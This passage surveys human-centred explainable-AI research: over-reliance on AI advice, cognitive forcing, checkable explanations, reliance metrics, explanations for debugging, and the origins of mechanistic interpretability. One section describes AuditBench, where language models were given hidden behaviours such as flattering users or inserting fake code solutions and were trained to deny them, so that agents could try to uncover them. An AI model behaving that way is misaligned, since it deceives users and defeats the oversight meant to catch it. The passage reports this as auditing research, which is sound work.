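If this is right, the remedy is to make people think. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such functions on 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, then chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter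 of the meals. People saw the advice and explanation immediately in the ordinary conditions, while in the forcing conditions they first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

| Correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

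Forcing more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, but people with forcing still did much worse than those with no AI. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. Based on the figures, people with forcing appear to have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

The experiment doesn't show whether people thought harder about the explanations or just about the food. Every reported condition with an AI included an explanation, so the experiment didn't test forcing with advice alone.

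People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into halves by how much they enjoy mental effort (their "need for cognition"). When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% in the half that enjoyed effort more. In the other half, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant.

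Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and others. The evidence for this is weak, because both halves of the participants gained similar amounts in identifying the ingredient alone (21 and 17 points), and testing each half separately cannot show that they differ. The half that enjoyed mental effort also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

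*Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that adding friction through cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically, and contribute to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

### Effort and reward

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, doubted that over-reliance is an unavoidable habit. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the reward for being right. In many earlier experiments, using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so it gave people no new reason to check. For example, reading an argument for the answer to a comprehension question is about as much work as answering the question.

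They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25), the highlighted path did not clearly change over-reliance, although the researchers had expected it to reduce over-reliance on the medium ones. On large mazes (50 × 50), people shown the path accepted fewer wrong answers and, in an exploratory analysis, were also more accurate.

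The benefit disappeared when written directions ("left, up, right") replaced the highlighting, even though they described the same path. When the researchers instead turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers on large mazes when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, which suggests that over-reliance is not purely a habit. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of a possible payment of 100 credits to have an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

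A weakness of this account is that researchers can use it to excuse almost any disappointing result. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues had preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect, stopped early and did not report the results. They later suggested that five paragraphs had been too easy, because many participants skimmed for keywords. That may be true, but researchers could say the same of any experiment with no effect, unless they measure the effort beforehand. Another limitation is that the maze explanations showed every mistake as a line through a wall, whereas real explanations rarely show mistakes so plainly.

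### Can a person check the answer?

Fok and Weld had both worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposed that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws a path, she only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. She can quickly accept the good answers and save her effort for the rest, so even an AI that is less accurate than she is can improve her results.

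Many problems in mathematics and computer science have solutions that are easier to check than to find. It can take a very long time to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each connection once. Checking a proof is also often much easier than finding one.

Sometimes only one answer is checkable. A path through a wall shows that this path fails, but not that the maze has no exit.

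Unlike the path, most explanations in XAI research don't let the user verify the AI's answer. A LIME explanation might show a loan officer that debt counted heavily against an applicant, but it cannot show whether the applicant will repay. She can't check that when she makes the decision, because repayment depends partly on events that have not happened yet. At best, the explanation might reveal an obvious fault, such as a misread payslip.

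Fok and Weld gave two reasons why even this seldom works. An AI can be wrong for reasons that sound sensible, and then a person reading the explanation notices nothing odd. It can also be right for bad reasons, and then a person who notices the fault rejects a correct answer. Even when she is right to reject an answer, she still has to solve the problem herself.

The same type of explanation can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If the AI highlights the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm where Einstein was born. If it highlights some praise in a movie review, the reader still can't tell whether the review is positive, since the rest might be scathing. Fok and Weld also considered it less important, for a single decision, that an explanation reflect how the AI reached its answer than that it let people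 check the answer. For example, a valid path out of a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way.

For evidence, they listed 29 results from earlier experiments:

| Could people check the answer with the explanation? | Complementary performance? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but advice and confidence alone also achieved it | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The perfect pattern calls for caution because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations were checkable, and the tasks differed in many other ways. The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the explanation and kept the task the same. They also show that an explanation has to be easy to check, not just possible to check, since the written directions contained everything a person needed.

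*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies Fok and Weld's argument to language models and likewise treats how easy a check is as a separate question. It cites an experiment by Si and others in which language models' explanations let people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

### What people already know

Checking usually requires some knowledge of the subject. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them highly educated and experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while they used AI advice. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the others guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that was right on ten of them.

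For eight cases, participants saw LIME's weights for the inputs. For the other eight, they saw two similar people from the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

| Correct answers | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Advice with LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Advice with similar examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

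Participants overrode the AI for three kinds of reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored a prediction to the contrary. Some disagreed with how the AI had used a particular fact. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case.

LIME sometimes weakened people's own judgment. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". In ten of the biography cases, people who had been right on their own accepted a wrong prediction after seeing LIME's highlights, and in four of those cases they did so even though they disagreed with the AI's explanation. Lack of engagement is unlikely to account for this, because these people were examining the explanations aloud.

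Judging by the counts that Chen and colleagues published, the examples helped people catch the AI's mistakes only when people could see that it had also been wrong about both of the similar people shown. The AI was wrong in 78 of the cases that people judged with examples. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong about both similar people, and participants got 20 right with the examples, up from 15 alone. In the other 55, their score fell from 23 to 14.

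Nobody in this study saw advice without an explanation, so it is hard to say how much the examples added. The examples also contained true answers, which LIME's weights did not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, lists example-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance, citing three studies.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

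Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can overstate over-reliance, because some may have made the same mistake without the AI.

Schemmer and others proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that avoid this problem by comparing a person's answers before and after the advice:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person is wrong at first and the AI is right}}$$

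$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person is right at first and the AI is wrong}}$$

Chen and colleagues' results show what the measures add:

| | LIME | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Income: relative AI reliance | 71% | 67% |
| Income: relative self-reliance | 43% | 50% |
| Profession: relative AI reliance | 72% | 58% |
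| Profession: relative self-reliance | 41% | 75% |

People shown examples kept more of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more good advice. Each percentage comes from only 14 to 24 cases. Both measures leave out cases in which the AI and the person's first answer were both wrong. In those cases, people shown examples ended up with the right answer 10 times out of 40, compared with 3 out of 47 for people shown LIME explanations.

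Both measures require participants to answer before seeing the advice, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies collected this first answer. Answering first is also one of the forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested, so collecting the answer may reduce the over-reliance that researchers are trying to measure. Ten of the 22 studies used this newer approach, ten used older counts of over- and under-reliance, and two used a third scheme, so their results are hard to compare.

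Judging reliance by outcomes also makes it depend on luck. Fok and Weld imagined two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. An officer who follows the advice both times has relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although she could not tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call her reliance appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than she would. This standard is fairer, but it requires estimating how well she and the AI would each do on such applications.

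Appropriate reliance also does not guarantee good decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI categorizes only 10% of images correctly, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would score 82% with this AI (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and someone who is 50% accurate alone would score 55%, though both would rely on it almost perfectly. Fok and Weld therefore preferred to judge people and AI by their overall performance.

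*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) proposes measuring regret, the loss caused by errors of reliance. In its simulations of hard tasks, a good AI led to less over-reliance than a poor one (0.12 against 0.28) but more regret (0.44 against 0.17). The poor AI's users lost less by following it because they would have done badly alone. The users were simulated, so the result shows that the two measures can rank AIs differently, but it doesn't show how real people behave.

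Language models make overreliance even harder to measure. A model's answer can be partly right, or can concern a personal decision with no correct answer, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. For writing, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures based on how similar a person's text is to the AI's. Similarity can show influence, but a writer who copies a good suggestion has not necessarily relied on the AI too much.

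### What happens when tasks get harder?

The four accounts are largely compatible. People have little reason to engage with an explanation that is hard to check, and knowing the subject makes checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues include cognitive forcing in their own account as a way to make blind acceptance harder.

Researchers disagree about whether over-reliance is a habit or a choice, and the effect of the bonus suggests that it is at least partly a choice. They also disagree about whether explanations can help only by letting people check the answer. Chen and colleagues' examples seem to have helped by showing that the AI was unreliable, without proving any answer, but the study can't settle the point because it had no group that received the AI's advice without explanations.

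The accounts also lead to different expectations about harder tasks:

| Account | Expectation for harder tasks |
|---|---|
| Lack of engagement | People take more shortcuts, and forcing them to think helps only if they can still work out the answer |
| Effort and reward | People accept more wrong advice, and explanations that are easy to use help more |
| Checkability | Explanations help if checking stays easy while solving gets harder |
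| Knowledge and intuition | People defer more on unfamiliar subjects, unless the explanation teaches them something useful |

The results from the large mazes match the expectations about effort and checkability, but mazes are a favorable case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of support on two other difficult tasks. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on 60% of the questions.

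In the first task, people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. They scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI advice. Adding explanations, heatmaps and probabilities to the advice made no significant difference. In a separate study of 27 people solving the same kind of puzzle, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy.

On law school admission questions, by contrast, people scored 48.5% with ChatGPT-5's answer alone and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation, compared with 60% for the AI itself. With the explanation, they corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, up from 27.5% with the answer alone. Expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment raised the score to only 55.5%.

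Difficulty alone cannot explain this contrast, but checkability might. A reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to match a verbal description of a visual pattern to the picture, as with written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues did not test this idea. The result also complicates Fok and Weld's account, because they had classed the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' law questions as uncheckable. Either ChatGPT-5's explanations were easier to check than the older ones, or they helped in some other way.

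The law result needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it. The groups were small, and no group worked without AI. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting mistakes, so one set is probably wrong.

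## Do explanations help people find faults in a model?

A loan officer reads an explanation to decide about one applicant, but an engineer or auditor may want to know whether the model itself is faulty, for instance whether the bank's network reacts to a stamp on scanned payslips. To help them, the explanation only has to reveal that the network relies on something it should ignore, even if it doesn't show whether anyone will repay. LIME revealed such a fault in the classifier that used words like "Posting" to recognize posts about atheism.

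Many people use explanations to look for faults in a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 18 of whom had wanted to debug a model. Few user studies have examined this use. Rong and colleagues list only 15 of their 97 papers as measuring whether people detected undesired behavior. In experiments with planted faults, explanations often contained evidence of the fault, but people missed it or explained it away. They did better when they already knew what to look for.

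### A wrong age in the training data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. The researchers then built those problems into census data on who earned more than $50,000 in 1994, trained models on it, and watched 11 data scientists explore a model with a popular interpretability tool. Six used a GAM, which shows a separate curve for each input, and five used SHAP.

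One of the faults imitated careless handling of missing data. Data scientists often replace missing ages with the average age. Kaur and colleagues changed the age of 10% of the high earners (people earning more than $50,000) to 38, the average in the data. Suppose there are 10,000 people, including 2,500 high earners, and that 200 people really are 38, of whom 60 (30%) are high earners. The change adds 250 high earners of other ages to the 38-year-olds, so 310 of the 450 people in that group (69%) are now high earners. A model trained on these data gives 38-year-olds an unusually high chance of being well paid, which appears as a spike at 38 in its curve for age.

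The spike accurately describes the model, but the user still has to notice it and conclude that something is wrong. Four of the 11 data scientists voiced some suspicion. Another saw the spike, was "not sure why" it was there, and decided that it "makes sense". Another checked the ages with a statistical test, which agreed with SHAP because it used the same faulty data, and concluded "All's good!" If a bank then used the model and filled in missing ages with 38, it would overestimate the incomes of applicants with no recorded age.

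| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed some high earners' ages to 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split one employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into ranges such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
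| Outdated data | Asked whether a model from 1994 would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The last two questions more or less pointed to the problem. On the first four, participants noticed the fault in 11 of 44 chances, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

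### Where the confidence came from

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model no less ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two-thirds of participants gave it a favorable deployment rating.

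Few participants understood the charts. Every chart had an axis showing a score. Depending on the chart, 2% to 6% of participants could accurately say what the score meant. About half did not understand it at all, and many of these mistook it for the model's prediction or the true answer.

Some participants seem to have trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, and one said a public tool "must be doing something right". Some relied on their experience with similar accuracy figures. Others made up a story to fit the chart, including one who thought it made "actual sense" that the rearranged names pointed to a high income. People with more machine-learning experience were more skeptical, but the correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27).

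Everyone in both parts of Kaur and colleagues' research used a tool, so the results can't show whether the tools made data scientists better or worse at finding faults. The SimEvals experiment, which borrowed the age-38 fault, partly answers this. Its participants were told which fault to look for, and they did better with SHAP than with no explanation. The SHAP chart can evidently help people who know what to look for, but Kaur and colleagues' participants had to work that out themselves.

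### Broken image models

Researchers can test a wider range of faults in image models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested feature-attribution maps on four kinds of broken model, checking separately whether the maps showed each fault and whether people used them to find it. Been Kim, who had edited the first WHI proceedings, was a co-author.

To create one fault, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then gave 97% of empty skies and forests the label of the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Most of the 15 attribution methods correctly highlighted the background.

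The maps were less useful for finding other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, the map for a mislabeled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label. When they replaced the weights in a trained network's upper layers with random ones, several methods produced almost the same maps as before, even though the network no longer worked.

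In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's answers and one of three kinds of attribution map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. A sound model got median ratings of 3 or 4. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on mislabeled data, giving it medians of 1 or 2. They also firmly rejected a model with random upper layers and one tested on breeds it had never learned. But they did so mostly because they could see that the models' answers were wrong, and they seldom mentioned the maps.

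The model that relied on backgrounds is a better test of the maps, because its answers presumably revealed less about the fault. Its median ratings for the three methods were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people failed to identify defective models using attributions. That conclusion is a little harsh, because for two of the methods the median was two points lower than for the sound model. It is unclear how much of that drop was due to the maps, because every participant saw one. Participants also knew what dogs look like, and might have relied more on the maps in a subject they knew nothing about.

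### Looking for a fault nobody has named

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered faults that users don't know to look for. In their example, an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, but she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The tag is a false cue because it predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

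If the engineer suspects the tag, she hardly needs an explanation. She can paste the tag onto X-rays the model put in another category and count how often its answer changes to the category associated with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to confirm the faults they had planted. They called a model faulty if the answer changed more than 85% of the time and sound if it changed less than 10%.

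If she doesn't suspect the tag, she has no such test. The maps can highlight it only if it appears in the pictures she picks. She must also ask for explanations of the right category, notice that the tag stands out, and realize that it is medically irrelevant. Success with a known fault is therefore little evidence that explanations will reveal unknown ones, which are the faults an engineer most needs help finding.

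Even a map that highlights the tag can be a false alarm. The researchers measured how similar attribution maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the false cue. Identical images score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0. The table gives the results for plain gradients on pictures with a tag.

| Pictures | Faulty model, which relies on the tag | Sound model, which ignores it |
|---|---|---|
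| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On the dog images, the fault-free model's explanation map was closer to the ideal map for a faulty model than the faulty model's own map was. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether her model was faulty.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps on pictures without a tag. On hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the four methods. They took this as a failure to warn of the fault, but by their own rule of thumb the maps looked only weakly alike, so they did differ. However, an engineer with one model has no sound version to compare it with, and the difference would not point to a tag anyway. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and argued that some post hoc explanations may be effective even for unknown cues.

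The researchers' third cue, a blurred background, was harder to find than tags or stripes. With every attribution method, it was hard to show that a model relied on blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

### Telling people that there may be a false cue

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some heard beforehand about possible false cues and others did not. Apart from a group with no explanation, participants saw one of three kinds:

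- SmoothGrad, an attribution map.
- The training pictures that had most influenced the answer.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes.

The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
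|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV suits known faults because someone must first choose a concept to test.

The explanations were of some use to people who had no warning. These people gave the faulty model a 3 if they saw any explanation and a 4 if they saw none, and the difference was significant for all three kinds of explanation. The training pictures probably made people doubt models in general, since the sound model also got a 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people rated the sound model higher than the faulty one. But a 3 means they were undecided, and an undecided tester may well let a faulty model through.

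### Can people tell when an image model is wrong?

A simpler kind of fault is a single wrong answer. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would recognize the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar pictures with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 pictures.

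People with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). Accuracy depended much more on whether the network was right. Across both groups, people were correct on 79.4% of the photographs in which the network recognized the animal, 36.7% of those in which it missed one, and 46.9% of those in which it detected one that wasn't there. Guessing would have given 50%. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of error, 43.8% and 49.2%, which appear to be for the group with maps alone. If so, the maps helped almost entirely with the network's errors, although people who had them still predicted those errors no better than by guessing.

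The maps also changed what people looked at. Among participants with maps, 84% of the features they thought the network used were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among those without maps. People with maps paid less attention to qualities of the whole picture, such as lighting or contrast, so they could miss a fault like the blurred background. Colin and colleagues' fox task, where maps gave no benefit, likewise involved something other than location.

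In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In the first task, participants saw one answer from an image model with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the category names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds.

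Two of the four methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a model that adds up evidence from small patches of the picture. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of the picture with prototypes. The table gives the results for bird species.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the model when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
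| Believed the model when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct answer of four, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct answer of four, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | | |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong answers. In the second task, people using Grad-CAM scored highest when the model was right, but did about as well as guessing (25%) when the model was wrong. They had apparently learned to recognize the map for the answer the model ranked highest, which doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

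Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were at least 6 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 11 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

Hiding the names made the test cleaner but less realistic, since a bird expert would compare the explanation with what she knows about the species. HIVE may also have been unfair to the prototype models. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objected that HIVE sorted the prototypes by category and hid their activation values, which many such models use to reach an answer. This objection doesn't affect the results for Grad-CAM.

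### AI agents as investigators

Recent experiments have used AI agents, which researchers can run thousands of times, to search for faults in models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviors in each of 56 language models. For example, one model flattered its users, and another slipped fake solutions into programming tasks. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

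The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best aid raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. A second language model wrote many varied openings, the target model continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than this. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost four points on models trained harder against confessing. One of these tools, sparse autoencoders, which split internal activity into patterns with short descriptions, helped in some cases, such as a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8. But the simpler method of continuing varied openings found the same bias in 15 runs of 16.

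The agents failed in some of the same ways as the data scientists. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder gave a strong hint, a pattern about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Others followed false leads from a noisy tool and asked fewer questions themselves. Human investigators may do better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and others in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

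All of these faults were planted, and *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had warned that results from such tests might not hold for real faults. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on odd behaviors they had found in ordinary language models, such as misreading a random-number function. An AI agent read a conversation and judged whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behavior. It could also consult one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, all of which had helped agents find planted behaviors in earlier work.

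None of the three tools improved the agent's judgments, whichever of three companies' models was used as the predictor. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior itself, but rarely the connection between them. One tool describes internal activity in sentences, and its descriptions explicitly included the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behavior. The agent was not allowed to edit the prompt and see what happened, although anyone with access to the model can do this and it would have given the answer directly.

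## Why did human-centered work leave model internals to others?

Human-centered researchers had done little work on model internals in the first place. Before 2020, the main machine-learning workshop on explanation was mostly about simple models and post hoc methods, and people who studied the insides of neural networks had other places to meet. In 2020, Chris Olah's group at OpenAI began to call its research on internals "mechanistic" because Olah wanted to distinguish it from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. Doubts about such methods also gave researchers a reason to test explanations on people. It is less clear why human-centered researchers didn't take up internals later, because most of the likely reasons are inferred from timing.

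### Was there anything to leave?

Only a few of the 24 papers at the first WHI were about the internals of neural networks. ICML lists the economist Susan Athey and the psychologist Jacob Feldman among its invited speakers. For WHI 2017, ICML lists nine papers, and judging by their titles, none was about network internals. At most two of the 17 papers it lists for WHI 2018 were. One was about visualizing recurrent networks that read electrocardiograms, and the other was about interpreting embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model learns for each item in a knowledge base.

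These counts are rough because a title can leave out much of what a paper covers. Some of the other 2018 papers analyzed saliency maps and similar methods for neural networks. Many of those methods compute gradients through the whole network, but their scores don't show what any neuron does.

ICML attendees interested in neurons could go to a different workshop. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) won the best paper award at the *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* for *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, a way of showing the different types of feature that each neuron has learned. The next edition was scheduled for the same day as WHI, in another room (ICML, *Workshop Program*, 2017). Its organizers argued that visualization could help people understand deep networks and find better ways to design them (ICML, *Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning*).

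Researchers who studied the internals of language models also had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, which began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In *Mechanistic?*, a history of this research, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) date close analysis of how such networks represent grammar to 2016 at the latest.

Some people connected with WHI did study internals, but they published the work elsewhere. Been Kim, a WHI editor, and Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who spoke there in 2018, co-wrote a 2019 NeurIPS paper on the geometry of internal representations in the language model BERT. HCXAI's founders had been working on other topics, such as what users ask about AI products and how a program might narrate its moves in a video game.

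### How mechanistic interpretability got its name

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, "machine learning" still mostly meant image classification in 2020, and "interpretability" mostly meant saliency maps. At ICML that year, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Meanwhile, several papers had reported that saliency maps could be unreliable.

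Olah explained in 2024 that he had introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps. Many of his former colleagues at Google Brain had been deeply skeptical of the maps, and he recalled that one senior colleague dismissed all interpretability research because of them. Olah wanted such skeptics to see that his work was different and reconsider.

This is a recollection from years later, but older articles support it. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article that Olah co-wrote, distinguished the question of which part of an image is responsible for a network's response from the question of what a neuron responds to in general. Saliency maps address the first question. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used the word "mechanistic" in the author contributions note of *Zoom In* (2020), where they dated Olah's first attempts to understand neurons through their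 weights to 2018.

*Zoom In* is about InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues called what its neurons respond to "features", and a group of features with the weights between them a "circuit". One example is a set of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. An earlier layer has simpler curve detectors. The weights from these to a later detector are positive along the curve it responds to, so the later detector responds when several short pieces line up. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress it. To test this account, the researchers set all the weights by hand to match it, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

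Olah and colleagues also noted that people with a background in deep learning often wanted a benchmark for judging such research, and that people from HCI might want user studies. They proposed a third standard from natural science, in which researchers make claims about a network that an experiment could prove wrong. They argued that standards based on usefulness don't show whether researchers are learning something true.

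Suppose a researcher thinks that one neuron in the bank's network responds only to debts above £8,000 and lowers the score. She can test this without recruiting participants by cutting the neuron's connection to the score and running the edited network. If she is right, scores will rise for applicants who owe more than £8,000 and stay the same for the others, and she will have learned something about the network, whether or not it helps a loan officer.

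Olah and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of this standard, which is that a claim about one circuit covers very little of what a network does. Some neurons are also hard to describe simply. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

So the people who named mechanistic interpretability knew about user studies and explained why they chose a different test. A later essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series that Olah and others continued at the AI company Anthropic, moved slightly further from the methods of HCI. It warned that in a young field, summary statistics can mislead researchers or hide the complexity they are trying to study. The HCI experiments relied on such statistics, mostly by comparing average scores between groups.

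The separation was not complete, though. Olah first presented the ideas from *Zoom In* in a 2019 keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI.

### Two communities with similar methods

In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned from image models to language models, whose internals other researchers had studied for years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the two groups had similar goals and methods but hardly knew of each other. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, and were worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only meetings. When they began to publish at academic conferences, established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods.

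Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest covers only research that finds the causes of a network's output in its intermediate computations, while a looser one covers any study of internals. Some people use the word only for work by the newer community, and others use it for almost all interpretability research. The term's boundaries can be odd. A popular 2022 guide called one technique mechanistic but credited it to a paper it classed as not mechanistic. The newer community has even adopted gradient-based attribution, the family of methods Olah had wanted to distance himself from.

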